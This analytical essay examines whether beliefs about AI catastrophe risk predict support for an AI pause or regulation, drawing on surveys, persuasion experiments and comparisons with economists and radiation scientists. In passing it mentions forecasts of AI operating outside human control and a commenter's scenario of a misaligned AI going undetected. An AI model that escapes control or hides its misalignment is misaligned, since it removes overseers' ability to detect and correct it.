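The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, asked national security practitioners for both numbers. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team sent 350 invitations through professional networks and respondents' recommendations. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey and received $150 each. Of these, 87% work or have worked for the US government, and 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. The project had support from the Future of Life Institute, which hosts a statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely.

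Tkeshelashvili and colleagues paraphrase the questions instead of printing them. One asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe "killing more than 10 million people before 2050". The other asked for the highest risk of catastrophe that society should tolerate to gain "the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership". Respondents chose from probability ranges.

On the first question, 26% put the risk at 10% or more. Another 14% put it between 5% and 10%, going by the total in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Answers to the second question varied widely:

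| Highest risk society should accept | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | 35% |
| 1% to under 5% (by subtraction) | About 15% |
| 5% to under 20% | 14% |
| 20% or more | 12% |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% |

Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than the maximum they thought society should accept, 16% put it in the same range, and 39% put it in a lower one. The survey's main finding, that 61% put the risk at or above their own threshold, combines the first two groups.

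That is 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took part. Because so few people answered, the 95% confidence interval for the 61% is wide, from about 48% to 72%. The nine people who chose the same range for the risk and for their threshold could be slightly above or slightly below their thresholds, so only 25 people, or 45% of those who answered, were clearly above. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sometimes write that most experts put the risk above their threshold, but fewer than half clearly did.

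The report also describes the threshold question in two ways, as the most risk society should accept (in the text) and as the level of risk at which pursuing AI leadership would be unacceptable (in a chart caption). Someone who chose "1% to under 5%" might accept a 3% risk under the first description but not the second.

Exceeding a threshold also doesn't amount to supporting a particular policy. The question didn't specify a restriction, so a respondent could find the risk unacceptable and still oppose a pause because they expected it to fail. When asked separately how to balance the speed of AI development against safety, 32% of respondents leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, 29% favoured speed and 38% chose "balanced". If everyone answered, about 36 people favoured safety, and they could include all 34 respondents at or above their thresholds or none of them. Tkeshelashvili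 and colleagues don't report the overlap, though the Institute for Security and Technology has invited other researchers to analyse the data.

The definition of catastrophe matters too. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but most did not put the chance of a catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050 at 5% or more. Many apparently think AI could escape control without killing millions. A threshold question about loss of control might therefore have put a very different share of respondents above their own line. (The Institute's press release says that 33% of respondents expected loss of control, which confuses a probability with a share of people.)

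This survey can't show where AI researchers would put their thresholds. All respondents were based in the United States, many have worked on military or diplomatic problems, and the question weighed catastrophe against "AI leadership". A machine learning researcher in another country may not value American leadership. The team also warns that its recruitment probably favoured people who already see AI as an important policy issue.

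The spread of thresholds is more useful. Some respondents would accept at least 20 times as much risk as others, which fits the simple model of a pause, where thresholds are assumed to vary a great deal. If researchers' thresholds vary as much, their risk estimates alone will be a poor guide to their policy views. A practical problem is that about a quarter of these fairly expert respondents couldn't name a threshold.

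### Events as triggers for a pause

A survey can also ask which events would justify a pause, without asking for a probability. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, a small forum poll, listed three such events: a major disaster comparable to Chernobyl, unemployment above about 20%, and AI making AI progress perhaps ten times faster. According to the author's summary, voters strongly supported a pause after a disaster or a great acceleration, but there was "near zero support" for a pause triggered by unemployment. Since people could vote to agree or disagree, "near zero" may mean that opposing votes cancelled out.

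These voters seem to care more about the danger of AI than about its effect on jobs. But their answers don't show what it would take to change anyone's mind, because someone who already wants a pause could agree with every trigger. The author thought people were endorsing anything they considered good, even if it wasn't enough. It would be better to first ask respondents whether they support a pause now, and then show the triggers only to those who don't.

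One commenter raised a problem with waiting for a disaster like Chernobyl. A misaligned AI might go undetected, so there would be no visible disaster. A person could therefore think the risk is well above their threshold and still not see the event they were waiting for.

### Reading and debate

Threshold questions can't settle whether people's beliefs about AI shape their policy views or the reverse. An opponent of a pause might name a high threshold to justify a view they already hold. Randomised experiments can give better evidence by changing people's beliefs and measuring whether their support for a policy changes too.

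Field tried part of this with AI experts. Survey software randomly assigned each person one of four texts:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell explains the alignment problem
- Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about other technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the control.

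Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading the texts. Field found no significant effect, though participants were slightly less inclined afterwards to say that people overstate catastrophic risks and slightly more inclined to say that researchers should be concerned. Field plots these changes but doesn't give effect sizes in the text. Participants rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing, and several objected to the way one text extrapolated from past trends.

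Field suggests that this resistance reflects robust worldviews, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and people's two answers correlate at 0.7, a comparison of one text with the control would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 points on the five-point scale. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the effect would have to be about 0.45 points. A five-minute reading could easily have a smaller effect that still matters.

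Field reports participants' preferred timing for AGI only once, and there is no sign that the survey asked again after the reading. The experiment therefore can't show whether anyone who became more worried also came to want a longer wait for AGI. If the survey asked about timing after the reading, comparing the answers of people who read different texts would still be a fair randomised test, but with so few participants it could detect only a very large effect.

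Long debates have not changed experts' minds much either. The two groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament stayed far apart, and so did the worried and sceptical participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week follow-up. The worried participants' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was still 167 times the sceptics' at the end, down from 250 times at the start.

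Lack of effort doesn't explain this. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Some of the movement came from outside the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They changed their risk estimates because they expected governments to act differently, which is a reasonable way for policy to affect beliefs and is different from adjusting a forecast to suit one's politics.

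One sceptic said that a 1% chance that most of humanity would die called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". If everyone had such a low threshold, persuading someone to raise their estimate from 1% to 25% would not change the policies they support.

People less familiar with the subject seem easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk in which Soares argued that superintelligent AI threatens humanity with extinction. The talk was followed by a discussion that included counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by about 12 percentage points among people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments and by 3 points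 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. This fits the idea that beliefs shape preferences, but the talk could have changed both directly, and there was no comparison group. People may also have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted. Kestin and Soares report that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, but not whether those people became more supportive of making the risk a priority. That would have been more useful here, though only about 24 people could have shown an increase because the rest already strongly agreed.

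### Information experiments

Larger experiments have mostly studied the public's views on jobs rather than experts' views on catastrophe. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. They gave people different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but didn't meaningfully change their support for retraining or a universal basic income.

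The forecasts did not change people's policy views, but they also barely affected when people expected job losses to happen. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a change in expected timelines would change policy support.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found that reading political statements about AI changed people's policy views. In late 2024, the study randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

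These effects can't be attributed to beliefs alone, because each statement also promised policies. The pessimistic politician predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, so readers may have responded to the promise rather than the prediction. Support for regulating or breaking up big technology companies rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one, which suggests simply bringing up the subject had some effect.

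Battiston and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others that comes closer to changing a belief without promoting a policy. Workers watched videos of language models performing the most common core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation but not for traditional redistribution, so an experiment that measured only support for redistribution would have found no effect.

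*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), a trial registered in June, has a similarly clean design. The researchers plan to show 1,500 people a video about technology either replacing workers or making them more productive, or an unrelated economics lesson. The outcomes include people's expectations for the labour market and an index of their support for AI regulation, so the results could show whether the two change together. The registry lists no results yet.

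Some experiments ask people to imagine a situation, so they don't have to persuade anyone that it is real. Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a technology company and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Some were told that the company had safeguards against the model suffering, some that it had none, and the rest were told nothing about safeguards. The published test statistics imply that this information explained about 12% of the variance in support for the project, after allowing for the difference between researchers and the public. Stated facts can therefore affect whether people support an AI project, although it is much easier to imagine that something is true than to change one's mind about whether it is.

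Changing attitudes may not be enough to change behaviour. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of people said they intended to sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% did. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two large experiments in which chatbots tried to change people's attitudes and get them to sign petitions or give to charity. They found no evidence that the chatbots changed behaviour more where they changed attitudes more. The kind of risk a message describes may also matter. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, while jobs and children were the most effective.

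### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A good test would survey the same researchers twice. The first survey would describe a specific pause and ask researchers whether they support it, the lowest level of risk at which they would support it, and how much risk they expect if development continues without a pause. Kestin and Soares used a similar condition by telling people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which keeps expectations about a pause out of the risk estimate.

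A few weeks later, the survey team would randomly divide the researchers into three groups. One would read accurate new evidence about the danger, such as the results of safety tests. Another would read about ways to verify that companies and countries were keeping to a pause, which makes a pause more attractive but has little bearing on the risk of continuing without one. The third would read something unrelated. All three groups would answer the original questions again right after reading and a month later, to see whether any effect lasts.

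If beliefs shape policy views, the evidence about danger should raise both risk estimates and policy support. If policy views shape beliefs, the material on verification should also raise risk estimates, even though it contains no information about how dangerous AI is. If each reading changes only what it was meant to change, a third factor probably explains most of the original correlation.

The thresholds allow a more precise test. Evidence that raises risk estimates slightly should mainly increase support among researchers whose first estimate was just below their threshold. Someone with an estimate of 9% and a threshold of 10% might start supporting the policy, but someone with an estimate of 1% and the same threshold should not. If support rises equally among researchers just below their threshold and those far below it, the evidence probably worked in some other way, such as by causing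 general alarm or revealing which answer the survey team hoped for.

The team could assign each researcher who can't name a threshold a risk level chosen at random from 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, then ask whether they would support the pause if independent assessors put the risk at that level. The share saying yes at each level would show how thresholds vary across the group. The survey should also end by offering a real public statement to sign, since stated support may not lead to action.

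Such an experiment would need far more people than Field's. Suppose risk estimates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, support has a standard deviation of 2.5 points on a ten-point scale, and the two correlate at 0.4. If beliefs cause the whole correlation, each extra percentage point of estimated risk adds 0.4 × 2.5 / 15, or about 0.067 points of support. A text that raised estimates by six percentage points would raise support by 0.4 points.

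To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two groups, the team would need about 1,200 people if it surveyed them only once. Using answers from the first survey would reduce this to about 630, if people's two answers correlate at 0.7. If beliefs cause only half of the correlation, the team would need about 2,500 people even with the first survey's answers. Adding the third group would require 50% more people in each case. Grace and colleagues got 2,778 replies to their 2023 survey, so the experiment is feasible if beliefs cause most of the correlation but would be difficult if they cause much less.

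## Results from the public, economists and other scientists

Until someone runs such an experiment, surveys of other groups can show how closely beliefs and policy views are normally linked. One has a much larger sample than any survey of AI researchers. Another measured specialists' factual estimates, values and policy views together. If beliefs explain only a tenth of the variance in policy views among people who study those policies professionally, a similar figure among AI researchers would not be surprising.

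### Public support for regulating AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement that "AI requires regulation" was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much support differed between groups after controlling for country and the other predictors.

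| Group | Compared with | Difference in support (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| High education | Low education | 0.661 (0.073) |
| See AI more as a risk | See AI more as an opportunity | 0.634 (0.074) |
| High income | Low income | 0.623 (0.068) |
| Aged 65 or over | Aged 18 to 34 | 0.601 (0.079) |
| Answered three questions about AI correctly | Got at least one wrong | 0.257 (0.047) |
| High trust in technology firms | Low trust | 0.133 (0.080) |
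| High trust in government | Low trust | 0.123 (0.079) |
| Left-wing | Centre | 0.088 (0.058) |
| Right-wing | Centre | −0.044 (0.068) |
| Neutral on whether AI is a risk or an opportunity | See AI more as an opportunity | −0.212 (0.071) |

Perceived risk has the second-largest coefficient, but the top four are so close that their order could easily be due to chance. Trust and ideology are not significant predictors. All the predictors together, including country, explain 14.9% of the variance in support.

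Perceived risk accounts for only part of that. The differences between the three risk groups would explain about 5% of the variance if the groups were the same size, and at most 7% whatever their sizes. The maximum for education is 4%, so perceived risk may well be the strongest single predictor even though its coefficient is slightly smaller.

People who were neutral about risk supported regulation less than people who saw AI mainly as an opportunity. Some of them may have just ticked the middle of both scales. About 39% of the sample failed an attention check, in which they were supposed to ignore a question about their news sources and select only "Radio" and "TikTok". Careless answers add noise, so the true link between perceived risk and support is probably somewhat stronger than the measured one.

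People who agree that AI "requires regulation" may still disagree about what the regulation should do. In another part of the survey, people chose between pairs of proposals that aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation. They chose a proposal about 12 percentage points more often if it aimed at safety, and this preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky.

Higher education and higher income were both associated with more support for regulation. Yet support for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points lower among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. AI researchers resemble this group more than they resemble the public, so their support for regulation may be a poor guide to whether they want slower progress.

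### Two policy questions in one German survey

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. It used a Bayesian network, a model of which answers depend directly on which others. About 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI.

In one analysis, people's views of the European Union's planned AI rules account for 32.9% of the variance in support for legal requirements. Voting intention accounts for 13.4%, recent media exposure for 12.3%, and fear that AI will become uncontrollable for only 0.4%.

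The first three figures appear to be shares of the variation that the network can predict, not of all the variation in people's answers, which would explain why they are much higher than those from the seven-country survey. Support for legal requirements was 93% among people who thought the EU rules too lenient, 92% among those who thought them appropriate, 88% among those who didn't know and 73% among those who thought them too strict. These differences explain only about 4.5% of the variance in answers. Reducing the figures for voting intention and media exposure in the same proportion gives just under 2% each. This implies that the whole network explains about 14% of the variance, almost the same as in the seven-country survey.

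Opinions of the EU rules are themselves policy views, so their link with support for legal requirements is between two policy preferences. Fear that AI might become uncontrollable is closer to an empirical belief. It hardly predicts whether people want legal requirements, but it does predict whether they want stricter ones. Among people who strongly agreed that AI might become uncontrollable, 48% thought the EU rules were too lenient, compared with about 15% of those who disagreed. This fear explains about 9% of the variance in opinions of the EU rules.

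The same belief therefore seems irrelevant or moderately important depending on the policy question. When nine in ten people want some legal requirements, there is little disagreement for any belief to explain. AI researchers disagree more about how strict rules should be, so the 9% figure is the more useful comparison. The network can't show whether fear makes people want stricter rules or the other way round.

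### Experts and voters on 18 risks

In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 118 machine learning researchers and 396 registered US voters the same questions (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). Respondents estimated how likely each of 18 risks, ranging from weaker privacy to human extinction, was in the next decade or two, and rated its impact from negligible to catastrophic. They then said whether AI progress should accelerate, continue at its current rate, slow down or pause indefinitely.

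Voters rated the risks as both more likely and more harmful than the researchers did, and they wanted slower progress. Judging by the published test statistic, whether someone was a voter or a researcher explains at most about 11% of the variation in preferred pace. The difference between the groups doesn't show that voters wanted slower progress because they were more worried. Researchers also earn their living from AI, which could affect the pace they prefer, and only 120 of the 8,000 people invited agreed to take part.

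The survey is more valuable as a possible test of the simple model of a pause, in which support depends on the chance of catastrophe (p) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L), because the same machine learning researchers gave a likelihood, an impact and a preferred pace. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not report how these answers were related within each group, but they published the anonymised data, so the test could still be done.

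An analyst should combine the risks into a few scores instead of using all 36 ratings as separate predictors. With 118 respondents, 36 predictors unrelated to preferred pace would still appear to explain about 31% of its variance, because a regression fits some of the noise. Many of the ratings also overlap. Researchers' impact ratings for an AI takeover of government and for the collapse of civilisation correlated at 0.81, so it would be hard to estimate each one's separate relationship with preferred pace.

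The wording and placement of the question on pace may make the link look stronger than it would in another survey. The question asked what we should do "about risks from advanced AI" and came straight after the 18 risks. This encouraged people to think of pace as a response to danger and to ignore the benefits of faster progress.

### Economists' estimates, values and policies

Economists have argued for decades about whether their disagreements come from facts or values. In 1953, Milton Friedman claimed that people usually disagree about economic policy because they predict different consequences. If he was right, better evidence should produce agreement, and many people hope it will do the same in AI.

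Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tested this idea on specialists at 40 leading US research universities in the summer of 1996. They received replies from 65 labour economists (39% of those asked) and 69 public finance economists (66%). Each person did three things:

- rated policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour)
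- estimated quantities that should affect those policies, such as how many teenage jobs a higher minimum wage would destroy
- answered four questions about values, covering redistribution, efficiency versus equality, and individual versus social responsibility.

The answers on values were so closely related that Fuchs and colleagues combined them into a single left–right score. They then predicted support for each policy from the relevant estimates alone, the values score alone, and both together. The table shows how much of the variance in support each prediction explained for some of the 13 policy questions.

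| Proposal | Estimates only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the gasoline tax | 0.5% | 21% | 23% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 2.5% | 51% | 51% |
| Raise cash benefits for poor families (labour economists) | 4% | 47% | 51% |
| Make it easier to form unions | 11% | 36% | 41% |
| Introduce a value added tax | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | 18% | 19% | 31% |
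| End affirmative action | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| Fund schools from state instead of local taxes | 24% | 11% | 27% |
| Average of all 13 questions | 10% | 26% | 33% |

Even the 10% average for estimates is probably too high. The regression for value added tax used seven estimates from 68 economists, and seven irrelevant numbers would have explained about 10% of the variance by chance. Correcting for this across all 13 questions lowers the averages to about 7% for estimates and 25% for values.

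Specialists gave very different estimates, so agreement about the facts doesn't explain why their estimates were only weakly linked to the policies they supported. They were also overconfident. Fuchs and colleagues asked for a 95% confidence interval around each estimate. For the typical labour economics question, 41% of these intervals did not contain the average estimate. If the average was right and the specialists judged their uncertainty well, only about 5% would have missed it.

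Different readings of the questions explain only a little more. Economists can define men's response to higher wages in at least four ways, for example by weekly hours or by who has a job. Fuchs and colleagues calculated that differences between these definitions would account for less than a fifth of the spread in estimates. If every estimate had this much noise, correcting for it would raise the 10% average only to about 13%.

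These results may overstate the importance of values relative to beliefs, though. An economist who wants more redistribution is already close to supporting higher benefits for poor families, so the 47% for that proposal partly reflects a link between two policy preferences. Values can also depend on beliefs, since someone who thinks redistribution does great damage to the economy may give equality a low priority for that reason alone. Fuchs and colleagues considered this objection and were not persuaded, but they found it difficult to devise a test to settle it.

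Economists' estimates were most closely related to their policy support on school funding, where they estimated the proposal's effect on pupils' test scores. The relationship was also fairly strong for retirement accounts, where they estimated how much the accounts had added to national saving. Both estimates concern whether a policy achieves its aim. The nearest equivalent for an AI pause is e, the share of the risk it would remove. Surveys of AI researchers have mostly omitted e and measured how large researchers think the risk is.

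Even beliefs about a policy's effects may be only weakly linked to support for it. Labour economists' estimates of how many teenage jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate explained just 2.5% of the variance in their support for raising it. They may have cared more about the workers who would get a raise. A few extreme estimates could also have hidden a stronger link, since the median economist expected a 10% increase to cut teenage employment by 1%, but the standard deviation was 4.1 percentage points. AI risk estimates are skewed in the same way, so analysts should use their logarithms or ranks.

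In a small experiment, Fuchs and colleagues also reversed the order of the policy and factual questions in half of the labour questionnaires. Economists who answered the factual questions first were less likely to support higher benefits for poor families, even among those with similar views on redistribution. The order made no significant difference to average answers on any other question, so this result could be due to chance. If the effect is real, reminding people of what they already believe can sometimes change the policies they support.

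Economists' estimates and values together left about two-thirds of the variance in their policy positions unexplained. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that their survey may have missed some relevant beliefs and that economists may have imagined different versions of the same policy. Both problems are likely worse in surveys about AI, where respondents could take a "pause" to mean six months or several decades.

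### Scientists on radiation and nanotechnology

Radiation scientists have faced a problem similar to that of AI researchers, because regulators needed their advice before the evidence was clear. High doses of radiation cause cancer, but the effect of very low doses is difficult to measure. Scientists have proposed three main models:

- Below some threshold, radiation probably does no harm.
- The risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, so no dose is completely safe.
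- Small doses do more harm than their size would suggest.

Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, studied how scientists move from the model they believe is correct to the model they want safety standards to assume. The choice of model for the standards could change the cost of US nuclear programmes by more than a trillion dollars.

A scientist may reasonably give different answers to the two questions. She might think a threshold exists but want standards to assume that every dose does harm, because setting the limit too high could kill people, while setting it too low would only cost money. Someone who knew only her scientific belief would wrongly predict that she wanted a looser standard.

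Silva, Jenkins-Smith and Barke (2007), in *Reconciling Scientists' Beliefs about Radiation Risks and Social Norms*, expected scientists in a polarised field to differ both in which assumptions they thought appropriate and in how much precaution they applied. In the working paper, Barke and colleagues predicted that scientists who valued equality or worried more about the environment would want more precaution. They expected less support for precaution among political conservatives, those who preferred to leave decisions about technology to experts, and those who thought society may impose risks on individuals for the common good.

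Surveys of AI researchers could borrow this method by asking respondents for their own risk estimate, and then for the level of risk governments should assume when writing safety rules. The gap between the two answers would measure precaution separately from belief. At present, a researcher's support for strict rules despite a risk estimate of 2% looks like evidence that beliefs don't affect policy support, when she may want governments to plan for the possibility that she is wrong.

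Some of the radiation scientists worked in federal nuclear energy and weapons laboratories, while others belonged to the Action Network of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Combining such different groups probably makes beliefs and policy views look more closely related, as combining AI safety staff with engineers would. Barke and colleagues warn against applying their results to less controversial subjects, but AI is controversial enough for the comparison to be reasonable.

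Nanotechnology, which works with materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, raised similar questions in the 2000s. Elizabeth Corley, Dietram Scheufele and Qian Hu surveyed leading US nanotechnology scientists about regulation. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reports that these scientists mainly considered potential risks and economic values, while the public paid more attention to benefits. Corley suggested that scientists see regulation as protecting the public, whereas the public sees it as restricting access to new products. If so, the belief that best predicts support for regulation may differ between scientists and the public.

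The study also concluded, as quoted by Big Think, that economically conservative scientists were less likely to support regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no such link for AI among the public, even though their measure of ideology was also mostly about economics. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers' political position did not significantly predict their views on regulation either. One possible reason is that political parties had not yet taken clear sides on AI when these surveys took place. If they do, ideology may start to predict views on AI regulation.

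### How AI researchers compare

Among the public and economists, beliefs or perceptions of risk typically explain 5% to 10% of the variance in a policy view. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 and is near the bottom of the 6% to 25% range from the simple model of a pause. The results for AI researchers do not look unusual in comparison. The beliefs in Field's survey and the UCL survey seem to explain from almost none to about 20% of the variance in how fast researchers want AI built, and most of the predictors that Zhang and colleagues tested explained 3% or less.

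Differences in wording make a closer comparison risky. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI is more of an opportunity or a risk, which encourages people to weigh its benefits against its dangers. A risk estimate leaves out the benefits, so it might predict policy views less well even among the same people. Economists' values also had an advantage over their estimates in predicting their policy views, because they answered the questions on values and policy on similar sliding scales but gave their estimates as numbers. People who avoid the ends of any scale, for example, would give answers on values and policy that look more alike than their opinions are.

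R² also depends on the number of predictors. The seven-country regression used 26 coefficients to explain 14.9% of the variance. With 14,239 respondents, chance accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points of that. In a sample of 111, the size of Field's, 26 irrelevant predictors would explain about 24% of the variance by chance. A small survey of AI researchers could therefore report a higher R² than the seven-country study without having found any real link.

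The strength of the scientific evidence can affect how closely scientists' beliefs relate to the policies they support. When evidence is thin, as it was for low doses of radiation, scientists have to rely partly on their values to recommend a policy. They agree on the facts when the evidence is very strong, so their beliefs about those facts can't explain why they disagree about policy.

Labour economists surveyed by Fuchs and colleagues largely agreed about how much unions raise wages, with half of all estimates between 10% and 15%. These estimates did not significantly predict whether they supported a proposal to make unions easier to form. They disagreed more about whether unions make workers more productive, and those who thought so were significantly more likely to support the proposal, at least before the researchers took values into account. A larger effect on wages could also have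 been a reason either to support the proposal or to oppose it, because it means both more help for workers and more distortion of the labour market.

As evidence about AI accumulates, researchers may come to agree on questions that divide them today, such as how well companies can control their most advanced systems. Beliefs about those questions would then no longer predict who supports a pause, even if the evidence had changed many researchers' minds about pausing.
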